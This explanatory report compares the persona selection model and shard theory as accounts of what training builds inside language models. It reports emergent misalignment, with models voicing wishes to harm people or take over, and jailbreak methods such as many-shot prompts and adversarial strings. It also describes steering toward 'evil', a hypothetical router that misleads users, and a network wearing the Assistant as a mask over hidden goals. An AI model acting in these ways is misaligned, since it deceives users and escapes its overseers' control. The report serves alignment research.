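# Whether persona selection and shard theory are rival or compatible accounts of trained language models

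## How language models are trained and what the two accounts try to explain

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Companies train such networks in several stages to make AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, but nobody writes the assistant's character or priorities into the parameters by hand. The persona selection model and shard theory both try to explain what training produces in the network, and therefore why the assistant acts as it does.

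*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) named the idea that an assistant's behaviour comes largely from a character the network learned to simulate from text. Several writers had already discussed this idea. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as a theory of human values. Applied to AI, it traces behaviour to many separate influences on decisions, each strengthened by past reward and active only in some circumstances. Persona selection attributes behaviour mostly to the early stage of training, and shard theory mostly to the later stage, when reward is introduced.

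### Pretraining

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts this text at more than ten trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the opening of a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

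Predicting text well takes more than knowing word order. Marks and colleagues point out that to continue a worked multiplication, a network needs something like the algorithm for multiplying, and to continue a story, it needs some model of what the characters believe and want. In their example, a story that a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A persona is a character of this kind, with traits, beliefs and goals, that a model can simulate when it produces text.

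A base model continues documents, which often differs from answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. This report's running example is also a message from Lambert, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A base model might follow it with more of the same complaint, or with the next few posts of an imaginary web forum.

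### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. It starts from a fixed layout for conversations, in which markers show whether a message belongs to the user or to the assistant. After the user's message, a marker opens the assistant's turn, and the network continues from there. Even the finished product is a network filling in one side of a dialogue, so Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose turns it writes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss although he isn't real.

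In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good replies, and the network learns to predict them using the same loss as in pretraining. The loss usually leaves out the user's words, so the network learns to write only the replies. For the panicking presenter, a good reply might acknowledge the stress, suggest one quick rehearsal and recommend some rest. After training on enough examples like this, the network answers such messages instead of extending them.

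In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own replies instead of learning to copy example answers. A scoring procedure gives each reply a score, called the reward, and the optimiser makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more probable and those in low-scoring replies less probable. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the policy is the network itself.

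In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network, the reward model. People compare replies to the same message, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3, using demonstrations first, then rankings, then reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

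Suppose the evaluators compare the sympathetic reply above with another reply to the panicking presenter, also adapted from Lambert, which tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. If they prefer the sympathetic reply, training makes replies like it more probable. But the reward is a single number, which doesn't show whether they preferred that reply for its kindness, its practical advice or just its length.

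Developers also limit how far reinforcement learning can move the network. A common objective is to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), where r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to message x, π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy at the start of this stage. KL measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. A less formal limit is that the network generates the replies that get scored, so, as Lambert notes, each update works on replies the network already had a real chance of producing. Pretraining and fine-tuning therefore supply most of the behaviours the network starts with, and reward changes which of them it uses.

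It is less clear how much reward can build beyond that repertoire, and the amount of reinforcement learning has been growing. Much of it now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and no one has to judge the style. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write out their working in a long chain of thought before answering. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the reinforcement stage took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the scale of post-training has risen sharply since. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, nine of them for Kimi K3, and then train one final model to reproduce their behavior. Marks and colleagues accept that heavier post-training could make assistants less like the characters found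 in text.

### What researchers can see inside a network

Evidence about what training has built comes from both the network's behaviour and its internal calculations. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that tracks something recognisable in the text, such as sarcasm or a user's distress. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so a single unit in a layer often responds to several unrelated things.

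Researchers try to separate these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains the main design choice, a middle layer with many more units than the layer under study. The autoencoder approximates an activation a as a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature and each f is its strength. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given input. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but the label can be wrong. For example, a feature labeled "coffee" might also activate on "coffins".

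A circuit is a set of features or other components that are connected across layers and together carry out a computation. For example, a circuit might detect distress in a message and make the reply more reassuring.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the direction, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To find a direction for warmth, one could collect warm and blunt replies to the panicking presenter and to many similar messages, average the activations in each group, and subtract the blunt average from the warm one. Lambert describes researchers steering a model with a direction for the trait "evil". At α = 0.5 the model gave slightly less ethical advice and remained mostly helpful, at 1.5 it suggested manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produced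 extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

Steering tests whether a feature causes a trait. A feature can be active during every warm reply without making any of them warm. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research, several agents found features that separated one sort of text from another almost perfectly, but very few of those features worked for steering. A feature that merely accompanies a trait is weak evidence about how the network produces it. Steering that changes the behaviour is much better evidence, although strong enough steering can also damage the model's output in ways unrelated to the trait.

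### The problem of untrained situations

Post-training covers a small sample of what users will later ask. By Lambert's figures, the original human-feedback recipe used about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for comparing replies and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a later recipe published in full, used about a million demonstrations and a million pairs of replies. Even a million examples leave out nearly every conversation the model will have, but the model still responds in some definite way in each one.

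The training examples alone can't settle how the model will behave in new situations, because many different policies fit them equally well. If every relevant reward favoured warmth towards anxious people in ordinary conversation, three policies could earn the same reward yet differ when an anxious programmer pastes in broken code and asks only for a fix, or when the reassuring thing to tell an anxious presenter is false. One policy is kind to both people and honest with the presenter. Another offers comfort whenever it detects distress, whether or not what it says is true. A third is warm only when messages look like the training examples.

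Real models sometimes generalize from their training in strange ways. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which developers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, which had no obvious connection to the code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind is called emergent misalignment. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code examples no longer made the model broadly misaligned. So even a complete record of which outputs training rewarded is not enough to predict how a model will generalize.

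An account of a model's values has to fill that gap. "Values" here means whatever in the model systematically favours some actions or outcomes over others. A useful account would predict which behaviours spread together after training and which changes in circumstances switch them on or off.

### Two answers, and what would make them rivals

According to the persona selection model, pretraining gives the network many characters to draw on, and post-training favours and refines a character who would plausibly have given the rewarded replies. On this account, we predict what the network will do in a new situation by asking what that character, called the Assistant, would do.

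According to shard theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which leaves the agent with many context-dependent influences on its decisions, called shards. To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, one asks which shards the situation activates and how strongly each one influences the decision.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research group where Turner then worked, illustrates the idea with a person who becomes more inclined to seek out a friend's company after seeing the friend smile. The claim is more general when extended to AI. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* quotes nine theses by the writer LawrenceC, the first of which is that agents are well modelled as made of shards.

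The two accounts might predict different behavior after a model is rewarded for warmth toward the panicking presenter. If the rewarded warmth is evidence that the Assistant is a caring person, the model should also show care where it wasn't trained to, for instance by being patient with a programmer who only wants a fix. If the reward has instead strengthened a response to signs of distress, a terse message without such signs may get no warmth. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Pope and Turner discuss this case, so both predictions are reconstructed from the simplest forms of their accounts.

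The accounts are rivals if, given the same training, they predict different behaviour in some situation or a different internal structure. They could agree about all behaviour and still disagree about structure. For example, two networks might give identical, kind replies to every prompt, while one relies on a shared representation of a caring character and the other on a dozen unconnected circuits. An experimenter could tell these networks apart by steering them. Changing the shared representation should alter all the kind behaviours together, whereas suppressing one of the separate circuits could leave the other eleven working.

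The two accounts are compatible if shard theory describes in detail what persona selection summarises, as the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules. "The Assistant is caring" would then be shorthand for a collection of shards, and the shards would explain how the network produces caring behaviour. This would be false if the shards varied so independently that no description of a character could predict what they do together.

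The two accounts can be made compatible in a looser sense by qualifying each of them, but this tells us little. Marks and colleagues allow that a conversation can draw out a different character, and a defender of shard theory can say that some shards are active almost everywhere. With enough of these qualifications, either account fits any result, and the conflict disappears only because neither account predicts anything. Comparing them is useful only if both are stated in versions that rule out some results before the experiment is run.

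## The persona selection account

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026 to state an existing idea more precisely and to gather the evidence for it. Some earlier versions of the idea make stronger claims than theirs.

### From simulators to the Assistant

Text on the internet comes from millions of people who disagree with one another, but most documents have one writer with one set of opinions. A network predicting the rest of a document therefore does better if it can work out what sort of person wrote the beginning. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, split equally among the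 three types, and trained a small network on them without labels showing which type wrote each one.

The network then produced articles in nearly equal shares too, with 31% fitting an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only the third type. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time. No single set of beliefs describes this network, but it can write as any of the three types of author.

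In September 2022, a few months before Andreas's paper, the pseudonymous writer janus took a similar view of OpenAI's GPT models in an essay called *Simulators*. janus argued that GPT was a simulator, and that the characters it simulated could have goals even though the simulator had none. On this view, GPT did not fit any of the types that earlier writers on AI safety had imagined: agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. In January 2023, Scott Alexander retold one of janus's examples on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which a user got a poor answer from GPT, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. Alexander also took up a suggestion by nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, that ChatGPT was still a simulator. On Alexander's reading, reward had confined it to a single character, the "Helpful, Harmless,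 and Honest Assistant".

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain why "a single character" is too simple a description, at least for base models. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They think characters work the same way. The model starts with a range of possible characters, and the conversation gradually narrows it. They take no position on whether the network represents these characters explicitly, but they deny that any agent with its own aims lies behind them.

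nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, turned to the assistant character itself, which developers had left so poorly defined that the network more or less had to invent it. Marks and colleagues build on all of this work. Like Alexander, they hold that the network is still playing a character after post-training. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they describe a range of possible characters that the conversation narrows.

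### The formal claims

Marks and colleagues state the model as four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas. This includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution, and each training example serves as evidence. If developers train the network to give reply y to message x, hypotheses on which the Assistant would have written y gain weight and the others lose it.
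3. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas. Because it is still a distribution, chance and the content of a conversation both affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determiner of how the AI assistant behaves. To predict its behaviour, one asks what the Assistant would do, as the trained network models the Assistant.

The second and third claims apply Bayes' rule. If z is a persona and D is the set of training examples (x, y), then P(z | D) ∝ P(z) · ∏ P(y | x, z), where the product is over all the examples. The text c of a conversation is further evidence, so P(z | D, c) ∝ P(z | D) · P(c | z).

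*R²A* (2026), a paper on making models adopt a suitable persona for each task, expresses the model's behaviour as an equation: π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) · P(τ | x, z) dz. Here x is the task and its context, p is any persona description that the user or developer supplies, z is the persona the model adopts, and τ is everything the model then does. The first factor, q, is persona selection, and the second, P, is persona realization, or how the model acts given that persona. An assistant can therefore fail because the context selected the wrong persona or because the network enacted the right one badly. The equation describes only behaviour, and according to *R²A*, selection and realization need not be separate modules inside the network.

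Developers can use the account to decide which replies to reward. Suppose a company wants its assistant not to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before each conversation. Developers could reward the assistant for denying that it has a system prompt, or for saying that it can't reveal the prompt. Both replies keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues recommend the second. The first is a lie, so training on it is evidence that the Assistant is a person who lies, and the model might then lie in other situations. By the same reasoning, rewarding warmth towards the panicking presenter favours flatterers as well as kind characters.

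Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training seems unlikely to have taught. They began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Both responses seem to draw on text about AIs and people. The paperclip case is weaker evidence because the opening strongly suggests a villainous character, so the response reveals little about the Assistant in ordinary use.

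### What the model leaves open

Marks and colleagues, unlike Alexander in his early version, do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona that stays the same across contexts. This difference matters for the comparison with shard theory. Their example is the many-shot jailbreak, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the assistant agrees to harmful requests. On their account, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything, so the network continues in that character.

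A single persona can behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. The paper adds that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could leave it a patchwork with values nobody intended.

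If an assistant is warm in one conversation and cold in the next, persona selection allows two explanations. The same character may be responding to different circumstances, or the second conversation may have selected a different character. Testing the account requires specifying in advance which features of a conversation count as evidence about the Assistant's character. These would clearly include a page of invented harmful exchanges but not a string of near-gibberish.

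Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find nonsensical strings of words and symbols that made models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that any network models the Assistant as more compliant after such a string. They suggest that the strings exploit bugs in the network and spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might spoil a character. They explain some strange mistakes in a similar way. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Their best guess is that the network failed to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no sums and that it knows arithmetic. This is plausible, but almost any result could be explained away by saying that the network played the part badly, so the explanation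 needs independent evidence each time.

The remaining disclaimers are less troublesome. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the exact syntax for calling a software tool. On this account, the network has then learned that the Assistant knows the syntax. The network can also stop playing the Assistant. When a user's entire message was an unfilled placeholder from a programming template, Claude Opus 4.5 continued what looked like the surrounding Python script.

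### A worked update

An example with invented numbers shows how the account explains emergent misalignment. Suppose the network starts with three hypotheses about what kind of programmer the Assistant is, and developers then train it on one example in which the Assistant inserts a security flaw that nobody requested.

| The Assistant is | Prior | Chance of inserting the flaw | Product | Posterior |
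|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.035, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. Carelessness is now the most probable explanation, but malice has risen from 1% to 23%. Since a malicious character would also do harm outside programming, the account predicts more harmful behaviour in conversations unrelated to code.

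Suppose instead that the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps for a computer security class, and that all three characters would have complied with probability 0.9. Each prior is multiplied by the same number, which cancels in the division, so the posterior equals the prior. This is how the account explains why training on requested insecure code didn't make models broadly misaligned. The posterior stays close to the prior even if the three probabilities differ somewhat. If the ethical character complies with probability 0.8, the careless one with 0.9 and the malicious one with 0.95, the probability of the malicious character rises only from 0.010 to 0.012.

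The arithmetic gives implausible results when repeated over many examples. A second unrequested flaw, treated as independent evidence, would raise the probability of malice to 63% and lower that of the ethical hypothesis to about 1%. After a few thousand examples, the network would assign virtually all probability to a malicious Assistant. Real models don't behave as this predicts, and Marks notes that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare even in models with emergent misalignment. Perhaps each example counts for much less than independent evidence would, or perhaps the network also assigns probability to other hypotheses, such as a character who sabotages code but behaves decently elsewhere. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, on which fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, somewhat too strong. Without a rule for how much each example counts, the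 Bayesian account predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Could it have explained the opposite result?

In the comments on the post, leogao objected that the account could have explained the opposite finding equally well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, so if models trained on it had stayed benign, supporters could have said the network had correctly inferred an incompetent Assistant. leogao therefore wanted predictions registered before the experiment.

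Marks replied that the right comparison is with the same model before the extra training. The scarcity of malicious programmers affects both measurements, so the rise between them is what matters. The worked example supports this. Malice becomes 23 times as probable, even though careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by nine to one at the start and still have more than twice their weight at the end. A hypothesis gains weight whenever the training example is more likely under it than on average across all hypotheses. For malice to become less probable here, a malicious programmer would have to insert such flaws less often than the average persona, which is hard to believe.

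leogao's point about base rates has more force when the question is how big the effect should be. Suppose malicious programmers are a hundred times rarer, at 0.0001, and careless ones make up the difference. The same example now makes malice about 27 times as probable, but this brings it only to 0.3%. A researcher who asked the model a few hundred questions could easily see no malice at all, and a supporter could call this consistent with the account.

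Marks and leogao also disagreed about what the training code suggests about its author. In each example, the user supplies an unfinished program and the model fills in a few lines that contain a vulnerability. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. Marks found this egregious, but leogao answered that programmers often run that command just to make an error message go away. leogao conceded that another experiment was harder to explain both ways. In that experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it lived in the 19th century.

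Marks granted that a null result would not have been strong evidence against persona selection, but insisted that it could not have counted in its favour. A success can be strong evidence for an account even when a failure would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 40% chance of appearing if persona selection is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Seeing it would then favour the account by a factor of 20, while not seeing it would count against the account by a factor of only about 1.6. But nobody wrote down such probabilities beforehand, which is leogao's complaint. Researchers could address this by first measuring how strongly a base model associates particular flaws with malice, then predicting which training sets will cause the largest rise in misalignment.

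### How much the Assistant explains

Even if the network simulates an Assistant, other things in it may also affect its behaviour. Exhaustiveness is how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona alone explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on exhaustiveness and do not settle on one.

The operating system view is at one end of the range. On this view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person living inside the simulation. The engine doesn't use the Assistant for ends of its own, just as the laws of physics don't use people. Post-training may add light machinery around the simulation, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but only the simulated characters pursue goals. If this view is right, anyone who fully understood the Assistant would have little left to worry about.

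The view at the other end is named after the shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction that has become a common joke image for language models. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly incomprehensible ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask. It could distort the role to serve those goals, as an actor playing Hamlet could slip in a plea for higher actors' pay, and it could stop playing the Assistant in unfamiliar circumstances.

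On the router view, which lies between them, post-training may produce a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, for example, the network could learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to a livelier character. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted to. A router could also mislead people without any character lying, by switching to a character who doesn't know the answer. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude, with a "goal" that one could guess from the training. Each stretch of the system's output would still look like the work of some persona.

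They mention other possibilities, including a network that simulates a whole story in which a sincerely helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt. Studying that Assistant's intentions would not reveal the coming change, since it has no plan to change. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, compares the list of views to free association. When a commenter asked why there should be nothing between a crude router and a full shoggoth, Marks agreed that intermediate cases exist and said the views only mark points on a spectrum.

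Marks and colleagues have two main reasons for expecting personas to explain a lot, the first being that post-training may add little that is fundamentally new. For example, a base model can already write good code but often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common in its training text. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, whereas Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

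The second reason is that personas offer an easy way to satisfy the training objective. A pretrained network can already simulate many agents with many goals, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a knowledgeable, decent person might show in conversation. Adapting that ability should be easier than building a separate agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go without human games, but those networks had no simulated people to reuse.

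Studies of network internals find that post-training reuses many existing representations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of the open model OLMo-3's pretraining that still largely worked for steering the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in base models' activations as accurately as in those of their post-trained versions, and presents this as direct support for persona selection. This finding supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations, but it is weaker evidence that post-training selects a character, because a simple habit of comforting distressed people could use the same representation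 of distress.

Post-training also leaves traces that a purely predictive model would not have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows some of the Assistant's preferences even when completing the user's side of a dialogue, but its base model does not. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating text themselves. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, because post-training mainly shapes that character.

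More reinforcement learning could make persona selection a worse guide to behaviour. Marks and colleagues say this did not seem to happen during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and think the account could become much less useful. In the comments, one reader predicted that heavy training would gradually distort the Assistant until it resembled no character in the pretraining text, without any second agent appearing. Marks compared this to a forelimb that has evolved far from its ancestral shape. The account would then be hard to apply, because asking what the Assistant would do is useful only if people can still recognise what kind of character it is.

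Some features appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and Minder and colleagues (2025), who compared networks before and after it. In Minder's setting, such features made up less than 1% of the total, but many of them concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that lay out a conversation, which are all central to how an assistant behaves. The true share could also be larger, because features that a network learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features it built later, and current methods would then mostly find the reused ones. A new feature for refusing requests could be an addition to the Assistant's character or part of a filter outside it, and Marks and colleagues say they have no good way yet to tell which.

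## The shard account

Shard theory began in 2022 with two arguments. Turner argued that people misunderstand what reward does to a trained agent, and Pope and Turner then used a similar picture of reward to explain how people come to value friends, food or honesty.

### What reward does

When reward arrives in reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm estimates which of the agent's recent computations contributed to it and strengthens them, a step called credit assignment. Turner objects to how textbooks often describe reinforcement learning, as learning to maximise a reward signal. He argues that this describes the score used in training, and that we can infer little from it about what the trained agent will pursue.

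Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person may have thought that seeing the friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, and some part of the brain directed the hand to lift the slice. The taste triggers reward, which makes those thoughts and that movement more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was having them.

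In another of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing trash, bins and its own movements, so reward strengthens computations about those things. If the AI later learned that the button delivers reward, it could press the button itself, but training would not have strengthened any tendency to do so. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, and he expected that most trained agents would not be reward optimisers.

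The argument depends on the training algorithm. Turner made it for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions the agent has tried. Some other algorithms estimate the value of every situation and use the estimates for later situations to update those for earlier ones until the values stop changing. In theory, an agent trained that way would cross the world to take a drug it had never tried, if the drug was rewarding enough. Turner replies that no real agent explores thoroughly enough for the theory to apply. The pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so Turner's argument at least concerns the right kind of algorithm.

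### How shards form and compete

*Shard Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the term "shard" to brains as well as artificial networks. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The baby's first taste triggers reward, which strengthens the reflex of grabbing a pouch right in front of it. Later rewards strengthen turning towards a pouch and crossing the room to reach one. Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict its surroundings, which gives it a model of a world containing juice, cupboards and adults. Eventually the baby can work out where the juice might be and go looking for it. The shard is now tied to the world model's representation of juice, and it can influence decisions when no juice is in sight.

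This attachment to concepts affects how behaviour generalises. Rewarding sympathetic replies to the panicking presenter might strengthen a computation that responds to the word "panicking". It might instead strengthen one that responds to the network's representation of a distressed person, in which case the model would also comfort someone who hides their panic behind jokes. Shard theory predicts that most shards will attach to concepts, although some may respond to particular words or sensations.

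Several shards can be active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans, meaning that each influences planning in whatever ways led to its favoured outcome in the past. The juice shard might bring a memory of juice to mind, for instance, making the baby more likely to form a plan that involves juice. The theory gives no special reason to expect the shard to draw attention to a pouch if doing so has never helped the baby get juice. A baby between an interesting adult and a bottle may switch between them as the strengths of the two bids change.

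The word "bidding" makes shards sound like little people, which Turner wanted to avoid. He guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models that they could consult separately from the rest of the mind. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people recall different memories in different moods. If a shard is partly made of memories about what follows from what, it contains a small world model of its own. Turner admitted that he knew little about how advanced shards would behave. *Shard Theory* goes further and suggests that some shards could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another, which might explain why people act against their own better judgement. A shard could therefore be anything from a reflex to something close to an agent, but shards are usually described as many influences that share one world model.

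### A toy formula

Pope and Turner did not specify how bids combine. A simple formula, constructed here for illustration, gives action a in context x the score

s(a, x) = b(a, x) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · wᵢ · uᵢ(a)

The base score b covers everything the shards don't contribute. For each shard i, the gate gᵢ(x) measures, from 0 to 1, how active the shard is in this context. The weight wᵢ is the influence the shard has gained from past reinforcement, and the preference uᵢ(a) is how strongly the shard favours action a. The agent chooses action a with probability π(a | x) = exp s(a, x) / Σ exp s(a′, x), where the sum is over all available actions a′, so actions with higher scores are more probable.

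Suppose the agent takes action a and receives reward R. A policy-gradient step changes each weight by ηR times the derivative of log π(a | x) with respect to that weight, where η sets the size of the step. Since log π(a | x) = s(a, x) − log Σ exp s(a′, x), the derivative has two parts. The first is gᵢ(x) · uᵢ(a), and the second subtracts gᵢ(x) times the shard's average preference over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The change is therefore

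Δwᵢ = η · R · gᵢ(x) · [uᵢ(a) − Σ π(a′ | x) · uᵢ(a′)]

A shard gains weight when it favours the rewarded action more than it favours the agent's average action. If its gate is 0, its weight doesn't change, however large the reward.

For example, a model with three shards might be choosing between a sympathetic and a brisk reply to the panicking presenter. The base scores are 0, and η and R are both 1, which makes the step much larger than a realistic one. The comfort shard has a preference of 1 for the sympathetic reply and 0 for the brisk one, and the other two shards have the reverse.

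| Shard | Favours | Gate | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Sympathetic | 1 | 0.40 | +0.50 | 0.90 |
| Brevity | Brisk | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Technical precision | Brisk | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Both replies start with a score of 0.4, so each has a probability of 50%. The model happens to give the sympathetic reply and gets the reward. Comfort gains 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and brevity changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. The sympathetic reply now scores 0.9 and the brief one 0.275, which raises the probability of a sympathetic reply to 65%.

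Now suppose a programmer pastes in broken code and shows no distress. The comfort gate is 0 and the other two gates are 1. The training step lowers the brisk reply's score from 1.4 to 1.15 and its probability from 80% to 76%. The model is now slightly warmer towards the programmer, even though its comfort shard is inactive, because training weakened the brevity shard, which is active in both conversations. In this simple model, training in one context affects another only through shards that are active in both.

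In real networks, training also changes the gates, and shards can share parameters, so a shard could change while it is inactive. The comfort gate might start to open for terse programmers too, or many gates might respond to a common cause. The formula therefore shows why a shard account can predict narrow generalisation, but it does not prove that generalisation must be narrow.

### The maze experiment

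In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), a team supervised by Turner, looked for shards in a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to solve mazes. The network takes an image of the whole maze as input and moves a mouse one square at a time. In the 100,000 training mazes, the mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the top-right corner instead.

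To test whether features of the maze predicted this choice, the team ran the network on 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the corner region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate. A statistical model reached 82.4% using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and both the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese.

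The last of these, straight-line distance, is the most interesting because it helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that only wanted its reward sooner should care about walking distance. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began, because shard theory suggested that the sight of nearby cheese would activate cheese-seeking. Networks trained with the cheese in regions of other sizes mostly showed the same pattern.

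Mini and colleagues then found that, in a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze) tracked the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable move at the fork changed 40% of the time, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding spot in the maze. Moving the cheese itself there worked better, which suggests that the network also had cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team hadn't found.

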